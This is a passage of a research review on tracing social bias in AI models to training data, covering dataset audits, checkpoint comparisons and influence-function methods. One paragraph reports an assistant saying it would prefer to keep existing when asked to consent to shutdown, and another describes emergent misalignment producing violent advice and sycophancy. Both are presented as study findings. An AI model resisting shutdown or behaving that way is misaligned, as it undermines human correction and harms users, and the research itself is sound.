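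The researchers expected the missing text to make models worse at handling writing by and about minorities. That is likely, but they didn't train one model with the blocklist and another without it, so the audit can't show how large the effect is.

### Patterns that models may not learn

A model may not learn a pattern that its training data contains. For instance, the bird classifier that Konforti and colleagues examined usually recognised land birds on water despite the shortcut in its data. Checking whether a model has learned a pattern requires evidence about the model, such as researchers' comparison of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, with models trained on it.

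Removing every suspicious pattern as a precaution can worsen a model's performance. Zech and colleagues' balanced dataset removed the link between pneumonia and the hospital, but it contained only 20,000 patients. The model trained on it scored 0.732 at Indiana, while the model trained on the much larger, unbalanced data scored 0.815. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the difference could be due to chance, but the benefit of the extra data may also have outweighed the harm from learning the hospital link.

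## Comparing patterns in the data with the model's behaviour

To find out whether a model has learned a pattern from its training data, researchers can measure the pattern in the data and the matching bias in the model, then check how well one predicts the other. Agreement on a single word, such as "nurse", could be chance, but agreement across thousands of words is unlikely to be. Even then, the pattern in the data may not have caused the bias.

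### Counting people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for LAION-400M in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Developers have used this collection of roughly 400 million captioned images to train models that connect pictures with text. The collection doesn't record who appears in its pictures, so the researchers had to add that information.

A detection program drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. The researchers set it to miss as few people as possible, accepting some false alarms. One person checked 200 images and found the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, a box surrounded something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the program missed somebody. The researchers then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. This left about 200 million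 boxes in 108 million images.

Three AI models that can read images sorted a sample of 3 million boxes by gender into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The researchers chose 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which labelled the whole collection. They labelled race or ethnicity in a similar way, with seven groups and an "unclear" option. The labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify themselves.

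Two people then labelled 648 images for comparison. They and the classifier never confused men with women, but they sometimes disagreed about whether a person's gender was unclear or whether a box contained both men and women. Race was harder to label. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the two people averaged 0.638, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.654. The classifier was therefore about as reliable at labelling race as a third person would be, but people often disagree with each other about it.

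To look for harmful associations, the researchers collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" or "suspect". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
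| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A group that made up 2% of all images and 6.1% of those with crime words would score about +206%. The person in the picture may not be the criminal. The list of crime words includes "prosecution" and "warrant", so the picture might show a lawyer or a police officer, but a model could still learn to associate the group with crime.

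The large figure for Middle Eastern people is somewhat uncertain because human raters often disagreed about that label. The figure would also be inflated if the classifier took cues from the setting, such as a war zone. The gender classifier did sometimes rely on context such as clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

### From the dataset to the models

To compare the data with models, Girrbach and colleagues used lists of words that describe people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They kept words that appeared in at least 100 captions, including 2,261 from the longer list. For each word, they took the captions that contained it and calculated

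dataset measure = images showing only women / (images showing only women + images showing only men)

If 300 pictures captioned "sailor" showed only women and 700 showed only men, the measure would be 0.3.

They first tested CLIP, a type of model that turns pictures and text into embeddings that can be compared. For each word, they calculated

model measure = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

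A positive result means that CLIP associates the word more with women. The researchers then asked how well a straight line could predict the model measure from the dataset measure, using a statistic called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors when predicting from the line / squared errors when guessing the average for every word)

An R² of 0 means the dataset measure doesn't help at all, and 1 means it predicts every word perfectly. For CLIP, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used. It was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 versions of CLIP.

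They also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". For each word, they aimed to collect 100 images that each showed one person of clear gender, and measured the share that showed women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for another.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias, which is easy to misread. R² uses squared errors, so with an R² of 0.64 a typical prediction error is still 60% as large as it would be without the data (the square root of 1 − 0.64 is 0.6).

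R² also describes differences between words, not the overall size of the bias. It would stay the same if the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images were 10 percentage points lower for every word. Stable Diffusion did draw mostly men for many words that the dataset paired mostly with women.

The comparison was inconclusive for race because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who weren't White. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the models reproduce the large racial differences found in crime-related captions.

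The researchers could compare 59 of the crime words for gender. All but "felony" leaned towards men in both the dataset and CLIP, but the dataset poorly predicted which words leaned furthest. They attribute this to the small number of words. It probably also mattered that nearly every word leaned the same way, which left less variation to predict. Investigators may therefore learn little from a good fit across thousands of words about the particular bias they want to trace.

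The researchers suggest that some of the variation the line doesn't predict comes from bias that spreads indirectly. If "captain" often appears with "football", and "football" with men, a model might associate "captain" with men even in captions that don't mention football. The training method may also affect how strongly a model picks up a pattern, and models may amplify it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the shape of the line explains little of the remaining variation. Some of that variation may also come from mistakes in the labels, which would lower R² even if the models copied the data exactly.

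### Why a close fit does not prove a cause

The models can't have influenced the captions, because the collection existed before the models were trained on it. But something else could explain why the captions and the models' behaviour match. For example, pictures of nurses and mechanics differ in clothing and setting as well as gender, and a model might respond to those differences.

The Stable Diffusion result shows how a close fit can mislead. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the two versions on parts of LAION-5B, but Girrbach and colleagues used LAION-400M, a smaller collection that they expected to be similar. The LAION-400M captions predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. An investigator who wrongly believed that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-400M would have taken the good fit as confirmation.

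A study of political opinions in language models has the same difficulty. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, chose three families of models whose training data barely overlapped: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled documents from each dataset and used language models to classify the political views in them. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they calculated

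(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The researchers then measured the models' own positions with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They phrased each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, because a model's answer can change with the wording or by chance.

Across the eight issues, the correlation between the data and the models averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Each comparison had only eight points, so the estimates are imprecise. Falcon 2's correlation was also 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

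The pretraining datasets also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. One model's training data would therefore probably predict another model's opinions almost as well as that other model's own data would. Choosing datasets with little overlap rules out shared documents as the explanation, but it doesn't make their political leanings independent. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't show that changing the data would change the models.

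### Searching for the model's own words

Another way to connect a model with its training data is to search the data for phrases the model has written. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo language models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops these models and publishes their training data. The data for the largest model the tool covers contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

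Reading all of that text for every search would take far too long, so the tool uses an index prepared in advance. The index treats every position in the data as the start of a passage and sorts the passages, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, a computer can look in the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. Searching 4.6 trillion passages this way takes about 42 steps.

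The tool also has to work out how much of a response matches the data. Suppose a model writes "going on an adventure tomorrow", and this exact phrase never appears there. In the sorted list, it might belong between "going on an adventure today" and "going on an adventure with friends". The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, so a single search is enough to find "going on an adventure".

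The tool repeats this search from every position in the response, in parallel. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one, then keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps up to 23 matches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. In the researchers' test on 98 conversations, where responses averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds.

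Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of a model's output. In one example, OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. The model might have written the same words without that page, because it could have learned them elsewhere or put them together itself. If more than ten documents contain a phrase, the tool picks ten at random, so the ones it shows may be no more important than the ones it leaves out.

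A text search can also miss a cause that shares no wording with the model's output. Thousands of job advertisements could teach a model to prefer Spanish speakers without containing any sentence that the model later writes. If the model answers only "invite to interview", a search for that phrase will find pages that probably have nothing to do with the preference. A text search could not have found the reward signal behind OpenAI's goblins either, though it could have found the goblin sentences in the fine-tuning data.

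The tool is therefore better at tracing a distinctive phrase than a shift in decisions. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output, address causes more directly, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

### Following a bias through training

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a bias is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, something in the training between them probably produced it. Comparing checkpoints can narrow the search to one stage of training, even when nobody knows which documents to suspect.

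In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the association between gender and 220 occupations in an early OLMo model. They sampled up to 100,000 documents per occupation from its pretraining data and counted words for men and women in sentences that mentioned the job. Words for women outnumbered words for men in only 28 occupations. They then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million texts about people in these jobs.

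The version with only pretraining reproduced the shortage of women and slightly worsened it. Fine-tuning on example conversations brought the share of women closer to that in the real workforce. After further training on preference data, the model over-represented women in most occupations. Even then, it wrote about women less often in jobs traditionally held by men than in other jobs.

Both later datasets still leaned towards men. In the example conversations, 61% of the gendered words were male. In the preference data, the imbalance towards men averaged 12.8% in preferred answers and 20.4% in rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model towards women. That is plausible, because training on preferences teaches a model what distinguishes a preferred answer from a rejected one. Someone who counted only the preferred answers would have expected training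 to push the model towards men.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak found a similar shift in OLMo 3 (*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, 2026). They asked four checkpoints for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender, then used another model to identify it in each of the 9,600 stories. The table compares the odds that a story was about a woman with the odds after pretraining alone. The last column shows what each result would mean if the pretrained model had written about women half the time.

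| Latest stage of training | Odds compared with pretraining alone | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2.31 times | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| Preference data | 2.77 times | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 times | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

The researchers looked for an explanation in the fine-tuning examples. Words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men, a difference they considered too small to explain the shift. Most mentions of the 15 occupations concerned men, which would be expected to cause a shift in the opposite direction. Simple counts therefore do not explain this bias, even though the data was completely open.

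Part of the shift may come from a change in the prompt. The pretrained model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, whereas they told the later versions to write a story. The largest jump coincides with this change. The confidence intervals for the three later stages also overlap heavily, so the evidence that each stage added to the bias is weak.

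### Hundreds of checkpoints

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from OLMo 2 and Pythia. They used pairs of sentences in which only one expresses a stereotype, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

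The scores rose early and then changed little. The smallest OLMo 2 model's scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, around the time its general language ability improved. On one of the two tests, its score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps.

A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference, but the untrained model scored only 21% on pairs about religion. It could not have learned any stereotypes, because it had not yet been trained on any text. The test sentences must therefore favour one side, perhaps through their length or choice of words. This makes changes in the score during training better evidence of learned bias than the score's distance from 50%.

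To see whether the scores followed the data, Yahia and colleagues measured how often the words in each pair appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the pretraining text. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here P(u) and P(v) are how often each word appears, and P(u, v) is how often they appear together. If "lazy" appears near "Italy" four times as often as expected by chance, the pair's PMI is 2. If "diligent" appears near "Italy" exactly as often as expected, that pair's PMI is 0. The difference of 2 means that "Italy" is more strongly associated with the stereotype "lazy" than with "diligent" in the text.

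Before training, these differences had no consistent relationship with the model's preferences. By step 2,000, the model tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a stronger stereotype in the text, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship persisted through later training. The timing supports the idea that models learn stereotypes as they learn which words go together. It doesn't identify the responsible documents, because developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so text from every source appears throughout training.

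The researchers also compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for the whole test. But only 72 pairs concern appearance, so the range amounts to 14 pairs, and chance could explain much of it. A further 25 models with different pretraining data had broadly similar biases. Some differed by only a point or two, and differences that small are hard to interpret with one model per dataset.

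Yahia and colleagues conclude that later training mostly preserves the biases learned in pretraining. They found further evidence inside the models. Disrupting the word for a group, such as "Italy", weakened the stereotyped preference, and putting back the model's internal values restored it. Values copied from the pretrained version restored the preference in the fine-tuned version about as well as its own did, and vice versa.

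Gadhia and colleagues' results seem to contradict this conclusion because the two studies measured different things. Fine-tuning can make a model write about more women in almost every job, while its carpenters are still more likely than its nurses to be men. Counting the women would then show a large change, even if a test of relative stereotypes showed little. An investigator who chooses a measure that doesn't match the bias could blame the wrong training stage.

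### Which models are open enough

Comparing a model's behaviour with its training data requires access to that data, and following a bias through training also requires checkpoints. OLMo 3 provides both across pretraining and later training. In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 release announcement, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data". In *Introducing Olmicro*, Wiggers (2026) describes five smaller open models that Ai2 released a year later for researchers with modest computing resources.

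Other models allow only part of this work. Pythia, released in 2023, has open pretraining data and many checkpoints but no fine-tuned version. SmolLM3, Marin 8B and Apertus 8B also have open data, but Ceron and colleagues left them out because their data overlaps with OLMo 3's. Yahia and colleagues could compare the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 but not the checkpoints in between.

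Researchers can also train a small model on text they know well. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained one on 37 novels by women, then used sparse autoencoders to look for themes such as gender and family inside the model.

Only the developer can make these comparisons when a model's training data is private, and even open data can disappear. LAION distributes links instead of images, and the copy that Girrbach and colleagues collected in September 2022 contained only 90.7% of the original pairs. The open models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so their findings may not hold for the systems most people use.

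## Estimating the influence of individual training examples

A model's behaviour can match a pattern in its training data without that pattern being the cause. Training-data attribution aims to identify causes by determining how the model would behave if a particular example had been absent from its training. Retraining the model without the example would show this, but doing so separately for each of a million examples is impractical. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the example's effect from the finished model and its training data.

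To use any of these methods, researchers must also express the behaviour they want to explain as a number. For the hiring model that favours Spanish speakers, this could be the average difference in interview probability between résumés that list Spanish and those that don't. Attribution can therefore trace a bias only after somebody has noticed and measured it. It also requires the data the model was trained on, because different datasets can produce the same behaviour.

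### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how much a single data point affects a result. Suppose a model with parameters θ is trained on n examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits an example z. Training searches for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss.

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L(z, θ), lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. At θ*, the examples' gradients cancel out. Removing z upsets this balance, and the parameters settle at a new point, θ′, where

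gradient of the average loss at θ′ = (1/n) ∇L(z, θ′)

Two approximations make this easy to solve. Near θ*, the left side is about H(θ′ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. On the right side, the gradient at the old parameters can stand in for the gradient at the new ones. This gives

θ′ − θ* ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature. The parameters have to move further to restore the balance where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

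A very simple model learns one number, θ, by minimizing the average of the loss ½(x − θ)² over its training examples x. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is the mean, 4. At that value, the gradient of the loss for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. The estimated effect of removing 10 is the gradient divided by the curvature and by the number of examples, or −6/4 = −1.5. This gives an estimated new mean of 2.5, while the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

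The error comes from using the old gradient. As the mean falls from 4 to 2, the gradient for 10 goes from −6 to −8, and −8/4 gives the correct change of −2. The error is large because one example was a quarter of the data. With a million examples it would be negligible, but it becomes large again when an investigator removes a large group. If 3 and 10 are both removed, the estimate is 2.75 and the true mean is 1.5, so the formula gives half of the actual change.

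To estimate the effect on a behaviour f instead of on the parameters, the investigator multiplies by the gradient of f:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The superscript T means to multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. The part involving f and H is the same for every example, so the investigator computes it once and combines it with each example's gradient.

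### Gender bias in word embeddings

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) is the classic use of this method on a social bias. It studies GloVe, a program that gives each word an embedding based on how often it appears near other words. Earlier researchers had found that such embeddings link science with men and the arts with women.

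To measure this link, Brunet and colleagues used an existing test with four sets of eight words: science words such as "physics", arts words such as "poetry", male words such as "he" and female words such as "hers". For each science or arts word, they calculated

association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

and then

bias = (average association of science words − average association of arts words) / standard deviation of the associations

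The score was 1.14 for embeddings trained on about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and 0.96 for embeddings trained on Simple English Wikipedia.

The *Times* model had about 86 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have had more than 7 quadrillion entries. The researchers avoided computing it by treating everything except the words' own embeddings as fixed. The Hessian then splits into separate 200-by-200 blocks, one per word, and the bias score depends on only 32 words.

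Many of the largest estimated effects make intuitive sense. Articles that increased the bias included an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. Those that reduced it included "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, so a search for those words would have missed them.

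Brunet and colleagues then removed sets of articles and trained five new embeddings after each removal, because random variation between training runs would have hidden the effect of a single article. The table compares the results for Wikipedia with those of a simpler method that chose articles using word counts. A fall of more than 100% means the bias reversed.

| Articles removed | Change in bias, chosen by word counts | Change in bias, chosen by influence |
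|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

Removing 1,000 articles from the *Times*, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the bias. The estimates closely predicted the scores after retraining, with an r² of at least 0.985 for both collections of text and for a second, harmless bias about weapons and musical instruments. But the removed sets contained the articles with the most extreme estimates, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. The estimates also understated the change when a removal reversed the bias.

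The 0.07% figure partly reflects a weakness in the test. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their sets. A few articles can shift the embedding of a rare word, which counts as much towards the score as any other word. But this weakness doesn't explain the whole effect. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe also cut the score from 1.35 to 0.11 in embeddings from a different program, word2vec, and a different measure of gender bias changed in the expected direction. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) treats the estimates' agreement with retraining as strong evidence that they are accurate.

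### Explaining unfairness by groups of examples

A ranked list of a thousand articles doesn't tell a developer what they have in common. Gopher, a system that Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) present in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, looks for groups of training examples that a short rule can describe. It scores each group S by its responsibility for the bias:

responsibility = (bias of the original model − bias after retraining without S) / bias of the original model

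Gopher starts with broad groups, estimates their responsibility using influence functions, and adds conditions to the rules that define the most influential ones. For larger groups, it uses a more detailed estimate that accounts for the removed examples' effects on one another. In tests on a small credit dataset, computing the estimates was usually more than a hundred times faster than retraining.

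That dataset describes 1,000 German bank customers, and a model trained on it favoured older people when predicting who was a good credit risk. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, and retraining without them reduced the bias by 55%. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that such groups may contain errors. But most of the older people in the groups had been labelled good risks, so removing them would weaken the link between age and credit even if those labels were right. Gopher identifies which records contribute to a bias, but someone still has to check whether they are wrong.

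A second dataset, on adult incomes, has a known fault. It reports household income for married people, and most of the married people in it are men, so men appear to earn more. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, nearly eliminated the model's gender bias, but Gopher left this group out of its top explanations because its ranking favours small groups. Removing any one of the three groups it did list reduced the bias by 12% or less. Gopher's estimates of these reductions were also far too low for this model, a neural network with one hidden layer of only ten units.

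### Reaching larger models

One alternative is to learn the effects of examples from many retrainings. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset and fitted a simple formula that predicts a classifier's output from the examples it was trained on:

predicted output = sum of the weights of the examples included

Each training example's weight is its estimated influence. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, predictions based on these weights almost perfectly matched the outputs of models trained on new subsets of the data. But fitting the weights requires training many models, which would take far too much computation for a large language model.

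*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation needed to estimate influence by treating a trained model's output as a linear function of its parameters. The method calculates each example's gradient, compresses it into a much shorter list of numbers, and averages the results over a few trained models. The paper applied it to image classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and CLIP. Its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits the model.

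In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of a network as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. They also used the same computation of training gradients for dozens of questions about the model, rather than repeating it for each one.

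When asked to consent to being shut down, an AI assistant said it would prefer to continue existing. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced this reply. In a model with 810 million parameters, these passages mostly shared words with the reply; one, a news article, argued that a government without a majority had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared a theme with the reply instead, and included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers took this as evidence that the assistant was imitating stories, which is a useful clue to where the unwanted behaviour came from.

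They also found that a passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. The word-pair counts used to compare data with a model's stereotypes usually ignore order, so they may include passages with little effect.

These results are indirect because the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the researchers analysed smaller models that had only been pretrained, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models trained in several stages, though it checked the accuracy of its single-stage estimates on a model with under 2 million parameters in the layers analysed.

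### Why deep networks break the formula

The derivation above assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Large networks rarely satisfy this assumption. Many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

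Researchers usually alter the Hessian so that it can be inverted, but this changes what the estimates measure. Grosse and colleagues explain that their estimates approximate the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example better or worse while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. They tested the estimates against that adjustment, not against retraining. A model retrained from the start could develop quite differently, so even if the estimates match the adjustment's results, they don't establish what caused a bias.

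The standard measure of how well influence estimates predict the results of retraining is the linear datamodeling score. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), for example, describes training a model on each of 100 random subsets of the data and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. The score is the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than guesses. Scores for language models can be very low. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 for its method on a 14-million-parameter model, even after a wide search for good settings.

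### Following the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates influence without the Hessian. Training is a long series of small updates, each based on a batch of examples. MAGIC works backwards from the model's final output through every update, using the chain rule to calculate how the output would have changed if each example had counted slightly more or less. It also fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out rather than the average of many possible models.

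The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and predicted how removing a random 1% of the fine-tuning data would change its losses on a knowledge test. MAGIC scored 0.97. Predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were no more accurate than chance, although part of the gap may come from the fixed seed, since those two methods were designed to predict average behaviour.

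Analysing each behaviour with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. The training process must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which can take some work to arrange. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, like the one for the mean of four numbers, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. In a later test on image classifiers, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed.

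Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) ran that later test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, where they tried to reduce the computation the method needs for many predictions at once. A single backward pass can analyse any weighted combination of predictions. Their method, SPELL, analyses a limited number of well-chosen combinations and uses the results to estimate the influences on each prediction. The table shows its results for 500 predictions by a language model with 92 million parameters, with 1% of the fine-tuning data removed.

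| Method | Backward passes | Score against retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods at both budgets, but an investigator who needs reliable answers about individual predictions still has to run most of the passes.

Computation may be less of an obstacle when tracing a bias, because an average gap across thousands of résumé pairs is a weighted combination of predictions, which MAGIC could in principle analyse in one pass. However, the behaviours traced in both studies were losses on individual test cases, and none was a social bias. The tests also removed training examples at random. Removing the most influential examples, as an investigator would, changes the model more and could make the straight-line estimate less accurate.

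### Tracing unwanted behaviour in language models

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, applied attribution to behaviour that developers would want to remove. They used emergent misalignment, a known effect in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. A language model then scored the results for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.

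Their method changes what the influence function explains. An ordinary one starts from a particular response, which contains many details besides the trait of interest. Kowal and colleagues first find a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to the trait, written as a list v. They then estimate how each training example affects

f = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the model's internal representation of a prompt x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.

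When asked a question about revenge, the fine-tuned model gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions attributed this answer to data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, and the new method to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers tested the rankings by retraining. Removing the examples with the highest scores substantially reduced the bad behaviour, and the new method did this better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model score higher for evil than training on all the data. This is good evidence that the rankings identify examples that matter. However, half of each dataset was bad by design, and someone tracing a real bias may be looking for far fewer bad examples.

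A test on ordinary conversations came closer to that situation. About 2% to 3% of the examples were toxic, and fine-tuning on all of them raised a model's score for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Using only the 5% of examples ranked safest lowered the score to 0.8 without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions. Some of that drop may come from using less data, since the score rose with the amount of training.

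The best method in that test also needed the least computation. It doesn't use gradients, and measures only how strongly each example's representation points in the direction of the trait. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, which also needs a computationally heavy calculation of the inverse Hessian beforehand. But the faster method doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example, and it sometimes failed entirely when the bad data had little obvious connection to the trait, as with mistakes in mathematics.

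In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make a text it has generated more or less likely, then measure which training examples' losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, for style as well as facts.

### Similar examples and real causes

Critics object that the examples ranked highest by influence methods often merely resemble the output. Kowal and colleagues cite a study in which simple word matching rivalled or beat these methods at finding the source of a fact. If that were generally true, attribution would add little to a text search such as OLMoTrace.

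Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern, and training one model on the full data and another on what was left. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they knew the removed sentences mattered. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question had the property.

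| Property | Example | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |

Word matching found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly and did about as well as the best influence method on questions. It did worse on the other properties, although the way the researchers compared answers put it at a disadvantage on facts. Attribution therefore found something that word matching missed, but a developer who assumed that the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact were its sources would usually be wrong about most of them.

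Many of the other sentences were related in a less obvious way. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, lacks a reflexive pronoun but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove such sentences to see whether they mattered, but they cite a separate experiment in which removing influential, indirectly related sentences hurt a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. This suggests that some of these sentences do matter. The explanation is less reassuring for facts, because two-thirds of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

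These models were small, with the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and the researchers used one random seed. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that larger models respond less to shared words. If so, it is also risky to save money by calculating influences in a small model and applying them to a larger one, as some methods do.

### Influence spread over many documents

Even an accurate attribution method may not trace a bias to a single training example. Grosse and colleagues found that a few passages had much more influence than most, but the total influence was spread over a great many.

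Influence can also be estimated for groups of training examples. Gopher forms the groups with rules, while Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to sort the training data by features such as conspiracy theories or crime. Removing groups chosen by their method reduced the bad behaviour more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. But the effect of a group is not always the sum of its members' effects, so group estimates need to be checked separately against the results of retraining.

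Different methods can also attribute a bias to different data. On three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets, scores from ordinary influence functions correlated with scores from their own version at only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could exploit such differences by choosing whichever method supports their claim. A company accused of using biased data, for example, could pick a method that attributes the bias to other data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the data. Influence scores are therefore best used to choose which examples to remove in a retraining experiment.

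### Choosing the behaviour to explain

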